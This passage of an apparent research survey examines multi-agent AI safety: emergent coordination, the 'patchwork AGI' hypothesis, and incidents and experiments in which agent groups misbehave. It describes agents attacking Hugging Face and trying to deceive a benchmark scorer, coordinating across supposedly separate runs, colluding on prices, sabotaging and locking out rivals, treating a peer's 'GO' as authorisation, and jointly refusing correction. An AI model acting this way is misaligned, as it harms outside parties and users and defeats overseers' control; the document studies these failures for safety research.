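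In a simpler setting, one number may be enough to predict whether a group will agree. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by De Marzo and colleagues with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, the agents saw everyone else's choices and chose again, with no memory and no reward for agreeing. Each model's behaviour fitted the same equation, which physicists also use for magnets. In it, a single number represents how strongly an agent is drawn to the majority. From this number the researchers could estimate whether a group would agree and how large it could get before agreement became very unlikely. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

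De Marzo's forecast works because it uses a number that describes how an agent responds to others, which testing an agent alone would not measure. The forecast concerns agreement rather than problem-solving, since neither option was correct.

Even after a group has settled on a convention, it can be hard to predict from the outside how many dissenters it would take to overturn it. Ashery and colleagues let populations of AI agents settle on a letter, then added agents that always used the other letter. The share of the population these agents had to make up to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. An earlier experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%. Each AI population consisted of copies of one model, and the researchers left mixed populations to future work.

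### A tipping point in theory

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) argues that better coordination alone can shift a population of agents into a new regime. In the model, agents meet in pairs and each chooses to go or to defer. Each loses 1 point if both go and gains 3 if both defer. If only one goes, it gains 6 and the other gains 2. Agents average 2.5 points per meeting if they choose at random and 4 if each pair always takes opposite roles.

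Each agent has a record of its past choices, which gradually fades. When two agents meet, each gets a noisy view of how their records differ. The one whose record leans more towards going tends to go, and this choice then enters its record. A small difference between agents can therefore grow into a lasting division of roles, or it can fade away. For a single kind of game, the outcome depends on a quantity called the loop gain:

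Λ = (2β/γ) × η × (1 − ρ)/σ

Here β is how strongly choices affect the record, γ is how fast the record fades, η is how well agents interpret what they see, and σ is the noise in their view. The symbol ρ is the correlation between matched partners' records. It is 0 for random matching and −1 if the platform pairs the agents most inclined to go with those most inclined to defer. Roles form if Λ is greater than 1.

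Suppose Λ is 0.6, so differences fade. If the platform halves the noise, Λ rises to 1.2 and roles form, although no agent has become more capable. Changing from random to ideal matching would have the same effect. In either case, tests of individual agents would show no change.

In the model, the spread of the agents' records could also help predict the change. Below the threshold, this spread is V/(1 − Λ), where V is the spread that noise alone would cause, so a spread of five times V would mean that Λ had reached 0.8. If there are several kinds of game, each has its own threshold, and roles may appear in one kind at a time or in all of them at once. An outside monitor would need the platform's records to measure the spread, and the operator has little incentive to provide them.

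Puelma Touzel adds that agents need some minimum ability, because even ideal matching cannot make up for agents that interpret the signals very poorly. This minimum is η = σγ/4β, so a platform can lower it by making signals clearer or records last longer.

These results come from theory and simulations of agents that follow simple equations, and the paper has no data from language models. The game rewards opposite roles by design, and the benefit is at most 1.5 points per meeting, not the ability to solve a new kind of problem. Puelma Touzel's link between this threshold and the arrival of general AI is therefore an interpretation.

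However, a hidden-profile experiment by Li and colleagues supports the simpler claim that tests of individual members can miss an improvement in the group's coordination. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents became far more accurate when they had to reveal all their facts at the start, although the model had not changed. The experiment did not test for a sudden threshold.

### Patchwork AGI

Puelma Touzel was responding to a hypothesis about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, define as AI that can do any task people can routinely do. They suggest that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

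1. AGI needs many different skills, and no single model has them all.
2. Agents with different training, tools and surrounding software have complementary skills.
3. Specialised agents are often cheaper than the best general model, so people will keep building and using them.
4. Common communication standards let these agents find one another and pass on work.
5. A network of agents can divide up tasks that no member could do alone.
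6. A network may therefore reach general intelligence before any single model does, possibly without anyone planning or noticing it.

The first premise has weakened fastest. Tomašev and colleagues supported it with evidence that most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person more than three hours. As of late 2026, the best models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Long tasks are therefore no longer a good example of something only a network could do, though a single model can still lack particular skills, tools or information.

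The second premise is reasonable for training and tools. The evidence is weaker for surrounding software, which made no obvious difference to Claude Opus 4.5 in the AI Village's informal comparison.

The third premise explains why specialists may survive, but not why a network would have abilities that the best model lacks. If one expensive model could already do everything, giving most of the work to cheaper agents would save money, but the expensive model would have been AGI before the network was.

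Communication standards remove an obstacle, but the hidden-profile experiments and the AI Village show that agents that can communicate do not always communicate well. The fifth premise holds only for some tasks. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report, for which one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them with code, and an orchestrator writes the summary. Kim and colleagues' teams did gain most in financial analysis. But each team consisted of copies of one model with the same tools, so the gains came from dividing the work and perhaps from a larger budget, not from complementary skills. Dividing the work made performance worse in Minecraft.

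### Will one model absorb the specialists?

A sceptic could accept most of these premises and still expect a single model to develop the same abilities before a group does, by learning what the specialists know. This has already happened in some cases. Gemini Deep Think solved an olympiad geometry problem without the geometry engine that earlier systems needed, and Adamczewski's single agents settled more conjectures than the elaborate AlphaProof Nexus. Kim and colleagues' saturation effect, if it is real, also supports the sceptic's view.

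A network can include the strongest model as a member. If it passed every task to that model, it would do as well as the model alone, so a well-run network should reach general ability no later than its best member. Better models may also work better in groups. In Anthropic's hidden-profile tests, for instance, groups of Claude Mythos 5 did far better than groups of the other models. It is more useful to ask whether networks stay far enough ahead of single models, for long enough, to matter.

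Some advantages of a network are hard to train into a model. A model cannot learn another company's private data without access to it, and it cannot act as an independent check on itself. A network may also hire people for jobs that need a body or rare expertise. Tomašev and colleagues count such a network as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, as long as its AI agents still set the goals and coordinate the work.

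### Recognising a patchwork

Besides market rules and oversight to make such networks safer, Tomašev and colleagues propose signs by which to recognise one. Each sign could have a more ordinary cause:

| Proposed sign | Another possible cause |
|---|---|
| Coalitions of agents routinely solve tasks, in many fields, that no member can solve | The members had smaller budgets or fewer tools when tested alone |
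| The hardest tasks that coalitions can do keep getting harder | The members themselves have improved |
| Some agents form stable clusters that exchange a great deal | The agents are talking more without achieving more |

Kim and colleagues' experiment illustrates the last problem. Hybrid teams averaged 44 turns per task and single agents 7, yet the hybrid teams succeeded slightly less often (45.2% against 46.6%). In a real network, it may even be unclear who belongs to a cluster, because agents can copy themselves, create subagents or disappear.

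Tracking the gap between the best coalition and the best single model, with the same budget and tools, would be more informative than tracking the coalition's ability alone. If the gap stayed near zero as both improved, single models would be matching the coalitions. If it widened across many kinds of task, the patchwork hypothesis would look much stronger.

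## Harmful group behaviour that single-agent tests miss

If tests of individual agents can miss a group's useful abilities, they can also miss its dangerous ones. Hammond and colleagues warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that groups of agents might develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Anderson quotes this warning in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* and argues that recent events have confirmed it.

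A group can have an ability that none of its members has if each member holds only part of what a task requires. In Spera's example, two agents could book a trip only by working together. It is less obvious how a group could have a goal that none of its members has. People have already misused groups of agents that each had safeguards, but cases in which nobody intended harm are more puzzling.

Developers rarely test for such cases. According to Anderson, the only multi-agent tests in the reports developers publish with their models are Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic tests of Claude Opus 5.

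### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among these 198.

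OpenAI also published a technical report, which gives the main dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin to leave one another notes on an internal service, and a team at OpenAI notices some of this |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks out the service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the notes, and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
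| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and break into the company's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–21 July | Agents gain control of an OpenAI research cluster. An alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in, and it discloses their role |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the units that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems. They also obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

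*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

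The attack on Hugging Face did nothing to improve the agents' scores. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary under the same title that the agents had found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. But they had read that the benchmark's scorer also checks how an agent obtained its flag, and they believed this check would disqualify them. They therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

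### The conditions of the test

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it ran them without the safeguards of its public products. When OpenAI first disclosed its involvement, it said the models had "reduced cyber refusals", meaning they were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Anderson writes that OpenAI intentionally disabled its monitoring systems, while OpenAI says the monitors that read models' reasoning "did not run" on these evaluations.

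OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. It also reports that the models were over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when given the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use.

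Better monitoring alone would not have been enough. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' earlier message board, but those on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI is still reviewing how it handled the early signs. METR's investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and left several questions open, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it is part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts. It warns that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was.

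### Was the attack an emergent ability?

The agents built on one another's discoveries. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials after another had asked for them on the board. When the same agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar capability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. But it adds in a footnote that, without further experiments, it is hard to know how difficult some of these milestones were.

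Nobody has run the experiments that the definition of an emergent ability requires. One would give a single agent, with its own notes, as many tokens as the 1,200 agents used in total. Another would run the same agents without a message board. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never used the board, but those agents are a poor comparison group because the agents most likely to find the board were those with impossible tasks and large budgets. Such agents might also have been the most likely to attack something without the board.

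The comparison would have to match time as well as tokens. The agents went from running commands on one unit to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, and by 13 July Hugging Face had shut them out. A lone agent might have worked out every step but been too slow. Anderson makes a similar point about Anthropic's search for software flaws, in which a swarm and independent agents did about equally well per token. Agents working in parallel can do more before defenders respond, which a count of flaws per token does not capture.

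At least one small ability depended on agents exchanging information. An agent stops when it submits its answer, so it cannot see how the scorer treats the submission. Some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others after their own runs had ended, even though this might make those runs fail. A single agent with many attempts could have left notes for itself, but if a researcher can block those notes without changing the agent, each attempt counts as a separate agent and the notes count as messages. The known gain was modest, since the one agent that sacrificed its run revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

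About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The group counts as mixed if the definition requires only two underlying models, but the Sol agents seem to have played a minor part, mostly repeating or using what others had found. Differences in the agents' tasks, information and remaining budgets were more important. For example, the agent that founded the board handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer became the main organiser. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this organiser. The incident therefore provides a good deal of evidence about copies of one model that share information, but little about what different kinds of AI system would do together.

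### Whose goal was it?

METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and record every reason those 100 agents gave. Nobody checked the classifications in detail.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
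| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| To help peers or the group | 21 |

Nearly all the agents were still trying to pass their own tests, so the attack mainly served a goal they already had. But some drifted away from that goal. OpenAI describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and information for what they called the collective. METR found others that knowingly ruined their own chances of passing to run an experiment for the group. Many of these had little budget left or expected to fail anyway, so they had less to lose, and other agents pressured them to go through with it.

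The group also influenced what its members were willing to do. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first accepted this as authorisation in place of a person's permission and carried on.

Agents sometimes influenced each other towards restraint. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset and asked for consent or a veto, another rejected the idea as social engineering. Some agents left the board because they judged the attack unethical, but Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report the swarm.

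Agents from other companies have also coordinated without permission. Anderson cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs that were meant to be separate.

### Collusion, overload and sabotage

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments are easier to interpret because the researchers chose the conditions and could repeat them. The experiments used only Claude models, so they too provide little evidence about mixed groups.

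In a pricing game, between three and eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Suppose two sellers each buy the product for 10 and equally split 100 customers who will pay up to 20 for it. At a price of 20, each seller earns 500 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 19 wins all the customers and earns 900, but if its rival responds with further cuts, both profits soon approach zero. The sellers therefore do better over many rounds if they keep prices high, at the customers' expense.

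Anthropic found that agents with a private channel began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Taking away the channel did not stop them, because a public list still let them exchange price information, and they matched one another's prices to the penny. Researchers would have to hide the prices to find out whether the matching depended on the list, since copies of one model with the same costs might choose similar prices anyway.

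Agents that behave alike can do harm without any exchange between them. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, about 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. One agent's persistence might have been harmless if the others had behaved differently. A test of one agent on an idle system would therefore miss this failure. It does not count as an emergent ability by the definition used here, because there was no exchange to cut off and the group achieved nothing.

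Anthropic suggests that a shared forum could help such agents agree on rules, but communication did not always help. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, agents could talk but still all settled on the same strategy. They betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score. Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to behave less alike, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. Mixing models may therefore reduce this danger, even though it has done little to improve accuracy in debates.

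In a further experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible instructions to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time. With every model it tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them, including by locking them out and planting malicious programs.

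With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, meaning that all three agents agreed on a settlement. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent shutting out the others or with no settlement. A truce did not always mean that the agents had behaved well throughout, since in some runs with Mythos models, one agent first won by force and then reversed the lockout. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can take forceful action faster.

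A truce can also leave people without what they asked for. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and when it won, the losers abandoned their own users' instructions. The three instructions conflicted, so at least two users could not get what they wanted, but the agents decided which two without consulting them. Asking a person to decide, as agents did in many of the successful runs, would have avoided this.

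### Agents among people

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, studied a more mixed group in February 2026. They gave six agents their own virtual machines, long-term memory, email accounts and access to a chat service. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The Kimi and Claude agents were on separate chat servers, so the study is a clearer example of people mixing with agents than of different models mixing with each other.

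In the first case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a fictional password secret, and later pressed it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually suggested resetting its whole email account, which belonged to its owner. It asked for confirmation and then carried out the reset. This damaged the account by cutting off Ash's access to its mail, and Ash did not reliably check that the secret was gone.

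This case involved only one agent, but the problem arose because two people had different claims on that agent. A test with a single user could not have revealed the problem. In other cases, agents interacted, including one that passed unsafe practices to another and some that shared libellous claims. In all, Shapira and colleagues count at least ten significant security breaches.

The researchers set out to show that such failures can happen, not how often they do. They also ignored the security advice that comes with the agents' software, which says not to let untrusted people message the agents directly. People started most of the agents' actions, and the study has no matching runs with one agent and one user. The study is therefore better evidence that mixed groups create opportunities for failure than that mixing different AI models makes failure more likely.

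### New dangers or enlarged faults

In these cases, groups may create new dangers, or they may spread and enlarge faults their members already have. Much of the evidence fits the second explanation. On 8 May, before any message board existed, a single OpenAI agent with an impossible task tried to break through its restrictions. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating and probing became more common during the training that produced the internal research model, and that the training sometimes rewarded it. Anderson concedes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

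In Vending Bench Arena, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

Tests of single agents may miss a rare fault that then spreads through a group. Suppose one agent in a thousand would find a way round its restrictions. A developer who tests 100 agents separately has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Among 1,200 agents, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds the way round. If that agent can post its method on a shared message board, all 1,200 may use it. Without the board, the expected number of agents using it would be 1.2.

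Anderson adds that copies of one model are likely to go wrong together. A model may behave well in most situations but badly in a particular one, and if many copies are in that situation, they may all start behaving badly at once. Evidence that a model has no lasting hidden goal would not rule this out. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring a group with a model that differs from those in it, preferably one from a different family. This should help, although models from different companies also share many of their mistakes.

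The second reading does not fit every case. One shop does nothing wrong by matching a competitor's price, and customers lose only when all the sellers keep prices high together. In the sabotage experiment, each user's request was reasonable, but the requests conflicted when combined. The agents were at fault for how they responded, but no test of one agent with one instruction would have produced the conflict.

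Developers could catch more of these problems without running whole groups by testing one agent among scripted ones. For the sabotage experiment, they could script a rival that keeps undoing the agent's work. Anthropic has tested gullibility this way. A single agent made ten to fifteen decisions using reports from four scripted sources, one of which gave false information at a set rate. In a route-choosing task, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy as the false reports became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

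Single-agent tests can only present situations somebody has thought of. OpenAI's testers would have had to imagine a message board and the kinds of requests agents would post on it. As Anderson argues, a single-agent test may bring out the same bad behaviour, but it cannot show how a larger group would develop.

Correcting individual members can also create new problems for the group. OpenAI is building training that teaches models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. But to solve a hidden profile, a group has to believe a lone member whose facts contradict the majority. Anthropic warns that making agents more sceptical of everyone would make them less likely to follow unauthorised instructions but more likely to dismiss that lone member, so they need to learn whom to trust and about what.

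### Do rogue swarms become more ambitious?

Anderson goes further and argues that rogue swarms (groups of agents acting together against their developers' wishes) will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they started from. The argument loosely follows an earlier post by Hu and Mallen and relies on three processes.

Anderson calls the first of these "formation". An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power, skill and access, so it is more likely to get stuck working alone and look for help. The OpenAI agents did mostly seek out others after getting stuck. Anderson expects that as agents improve, those that still get stuck will be the ones with the most ambitious goals.

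But an agent can also get stuck on a modest goal that is impossible. In ExploitGym, the agents were only trying to pass a test that was often broken. More capable agents will solve more of the hard tasks, but not the broken ones. Unless developers remove broken tasks or teach agents to stop, agents stuck on modest goals will also keep looking for help.

The second process is drift. If agents in a swarm occasionally pick up new goals, the more ambitious ones may spread further because they give agents more reason to recruit others. Anderson calls this speculative and concedes that the OpenAI swarm kept to its unambitious goal. Its main organiser seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after failing to find any connection to the programs it had to exploit, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. The agents' methods did become more ambitious, growing from requests for help into an attack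 on another company, and this escalation was dangerous even though the final goal stayed the same.

The third is selection. If developers or accidents keep destroying swarms, the survivors will tend to be more persistent and better hidden. In Anderson's example, OpenAI wiped the first message board when it rebuilt its internal service, and agents then created another. However, METR found that the agent that started the new main board had come across the idea by itself while stuck on its task. OpenAI thinks the model had learned to communicate this way during training. The second board therefore looks more like a new swarm produced by the same model than a survivor of the first.

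There is better evidence that swarms can leave behind tools and habits that later agents use. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found code and key material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrative access. METR also reports that a later wave of agents discovered the board and adopted the first wave's method of signing messages. Inheriting tools and habits could make later swarms more capable, but their goals would not necessarily be more ambitious, since a swarm can be persistent and well hidden in pursuit of something as small as a better test score.

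## Why well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved team

A team can do harm even when no member is cheating or seeking power. Its agents may all cooperate, follow instructions and behave well when tested alone, yet the team may produce something that one of them working alone would have refused to make or would have fixed. The single-versus-team gap is the difference in safety-relevant behaviour between one agent and a team built from the same model.

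### AI consultancies and software teams

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. In ten of them, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client whose request invited misconduct. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted to raise its market share and profits. The lender Countrywide had done this by making discriminatory loans, and later paid a settlement of more than $300 million. In the other two tasks, a software team built a news recommender or a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

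On average, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents met business goals better than single agents did, but ethical goals worse. An AI judge scored the ethics of each proposal from 1 to 7, using principles drawn from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. They also refused more jobs, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points excluding refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals also judged the teams' work less ethical (0.38 against 0.72 for single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1).

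The better business scores are weak evidence that the teams were more capable. In the software tasks, the two goals conflict by design, so a program that treats fewer patients automatically saves money.

Shen and colleagues found two likely causes in the transcripts. First, dividing the work narrows what each agent thinks about. Agents with broad roles in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, while those assigned web searches or financial projections contributed without considering them. Second, objections did not spread. Agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised concerns, and later stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation, and the agent in charge of ranking approved it when asked, despite having built a more balanced algorithm itself.

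The gap depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 48 points out of 100 to about 5 in the consultancy and from 15 to 1 on the sepsis task, but stayed at 14 on the recommender. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap. This is only partly reassuring, because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone, and GPT-5 mini's agents struggled to send emails in the right format.

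### The sepsis team

Several of the same researchers then looked for the cause of the gap and ways to close it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the sepsis task to five Claude models. The program had to decide whether to treat or discharge each of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and according to the instructions, a missed case was fatal.

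The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases, which meant treating at least 27 patients. The business goal was an average cost of at most $1,000, which allowed only 14 treatments. A program that kept to the budget would miss at least half the sepsis patients, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

In the basic team, a project manager split the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. The coders shared their files but could not message one another. The table shows how many percentage points more of the sepsis cases each other arrangement caught than this basic team, on average:

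| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 59.5 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Team with group chat | 54.2 | 15.9 | −2.8 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Team with safety document | 53.5 | 15.8 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| Team with safety lead | 78.9 | 23.1 | 37.6 | 15.9 | −0.6 |
| Team with both document and lead | 84.2 | 29.0 | 36.1 | 19.1 | 10.9 |

The top row shows the single-versus-team gap. Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap on this task but the smallest on the news recommender, where its gap was 3 points and the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. A small gap on one task therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap on another.

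### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. In a software team, each coder may test only one part, so nobody sees the finished program miss patients. Or an agent may see the problem and leave it to somebody else.

To measure this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and record whether the agent had:

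- run the whole program on real data,
- seen it fail patients,
- tried to fix the failure,
- said that another agent should fix it, or
- argued that it did not need fixing.

Sonnet had to support each "yes" with a quotation. Averaged over the five models, at least one agent noticed the harm in only 27% of the basic teams' runs. With Mythos Preview, teams also tested the whole program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to try to fix the harm once they had seen it.

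The researchers then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours could explain. Across all the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than the basic teams. Among runs that matched on whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference was only 3.9 points. The three behaviours therefore statistically account for 84% of the gap.

The behaviours may not have caused that much of the gap. The researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours, so something else could have affected both the behaviours and the scores. Sonnet also knew each run's result before reading the transcripts, which might have biased its judgements despite the quotations. On the recommender, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

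Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that a coder who leaves other parts of the program alone may be following instructions. Agents that change things outside their assigned work can also cause harm. The basic team's problem was that nobody was assigned to check the whole program.

### Which remedies worked

Peer review did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each coder a dedicated reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also tried each arrangement with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these versions closed the sepsis gap. In the earlier study by Shen and colleagues, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

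On the sepsis task, group chat closed most of the gap for Mythos Preview, less than half for Opus 4.7 and none for Opus 4.6.

Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, worked much better. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole program did not close the gap. This contrast fits diffusion of responsibility well, since a duty that everyone shares is easy to leave to others.

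The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with a safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing the work. The specification probably worked by making agents' decisions more cautious, since it did not make them test more or notice more harm. On the recommender, the combination brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of the single agent. It also worked best for the consultancy, where an ethics lead was outside the normal chain of command.

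A higher safety score is not always better. With both remedies, the Mythos Preview team caught a share of sepsis cases about 25 percentage points higher than the single agent did, but this would also have cost more. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choices as their target because they reasoned that an agent that sees the whole problem can better weigh the two goals. They also tested single agents explicitly told to take responsibility for safety. The teams with both remedies scored near the top of the range set by the two kinds of single agent.

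### What might change in a mixed team

Every team in these experiments used copies of one model. If the gap comes mainly from how the manager divides the work, mixing models would not remove it, because a coder running another company's model would still see only one part of the program. A different model might notice a danger that the others overlook, but its warning would be useless if the rest ignored it, as the consultancy's agents ignored their objectors. Mixing could even make things worse if the most compliant model wrote the final proposal after the more careful ones refused.

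Tomašev and colleagues suggest that copies of one model may have fewer conflicting goals than agents of different kinds. But the sepsis teams behaved badly even though their members already shared a goal.

A mixed team also has no obvious single agent to compare it with. Researchers would have to test each model alone, then compare the mixed team with teams made up of copies of a single model. A useful first experiment would change only the safety lead's model, because that role did the most to close the gap.

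### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

People may also want to stop or overrule a team. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts such correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines when an agent has reason to let a person switch it off.

Suppose an action is equally likely to gain 3 or lose 1, and the person knows which. Acting at once gains 1 on average. If the agent waits for permission, the person allows the action only when it is good, so the average gain is 1.5. An agent that is unsure what the person wants therefore has a reason to wait.

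The agent has less reason to wait for the person if the person sometimes chooses badly. In one version of the model, the agent's belief about the value of an action follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the person's choices are. The agent then waits only if μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, it waits when the value it expects is from −0.5 to 0.5.

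Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that two agents can each accept correction alone and refuse it together. In their main example, each agent controls one advertising campaign. It can launch the campaign, wait for a human marketing manager to decide, or scrap it. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, and their joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. The table gives the value that each agent expects, with the first agent's figure first:

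| | Second launches | Second waits | Second scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is off, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), so each is corrigible on its own. But if the second agent launches, the first does better by launching too (−0.10) than by waiting (−0.18). If the first agent waited, the manager might run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The second agent reasons the same way. The only stable outcome, in which neither agent would gain by changing its choice alone, is that both launch without asking, even though both expect to do better if they both wait.

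The agents in this example want the same thing and differ only in what they believe, so it could apply to a mixed team that shares a goal. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave an example with rivals, in which two nations' AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting is stable, but so is both acting, because a system that expects its rival to act would get 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting.

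The advertising result depends on the manager making mistakes, because a manager who always chose the best available option would never leave an agent worse off for having waited. The agents were also barely willing to wait.

If the joint value of the agents' actions is the sum of their separate values, individual willingness to accept correction carries over to the group, however many agents there are. Agrawal and colleagues call this condition "knife-edge", meaning that a small departure from it breaks the result. The term overstates the danger, because a small departure affects only agents that were already close to refusing correction. Suppose each of two agents waits unless its action is worth more than 0.5, and launching together adds a bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action would wait if it were alone, but not if the other agent acts, because its action is then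 worth 0.55. An agent that expects 0.3 would still wait, since the bonus raises the value of its action only to 0.45.

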